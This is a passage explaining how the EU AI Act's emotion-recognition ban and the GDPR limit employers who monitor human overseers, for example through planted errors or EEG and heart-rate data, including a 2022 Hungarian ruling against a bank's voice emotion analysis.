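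The European Commission interprets the safety exception as covering only the protection of life or health, not property. A hospital might be able to use it for radiologists, but an insurer could not use it for staff who check claims. The employer must also consider whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. Planted errors are such a method if the aim is to measure how many errors people catch.

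The Commission says that an employer may not use emotion data to assess an employee's work performance, even where poor concentration would be dangerous, such as around hazardous machines. That seems to rule out using the data in an audit, which would score individual overseers. An emotion-recognition system that qualifies for the exception also counts as high-risk, so it will need human oversight from December 2027.

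The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires employers to have a legal basis for keeping any record of how a named overseer performed, including a simple log of planted errors. The rules are stricter for health data, which employers may use only in specific circumstances. The GDPR has no separate category for brain data, but an EEG or heart recording counts as health data if it reveals something about a person's health, such as epilepsy or an irregular heartbeat. Employers can't easily rely on consent, because employees may not feel free to refuse.

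The GDPR also gives special protection to biometric data, but only when someone uses the data to identify a person. The AI Act's definition has no such condition, and the Future of Privacy Forum argues that this has caused confusion about which definition applies to the emotion ban. In 2022, Hungary's data-protection authority examined a bank that used AI to detect emotions in the voices of customers and employees. The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, outside the GDPR's special categories, but still found that the bank had broken the law and ordered it to stop analysing emotions.
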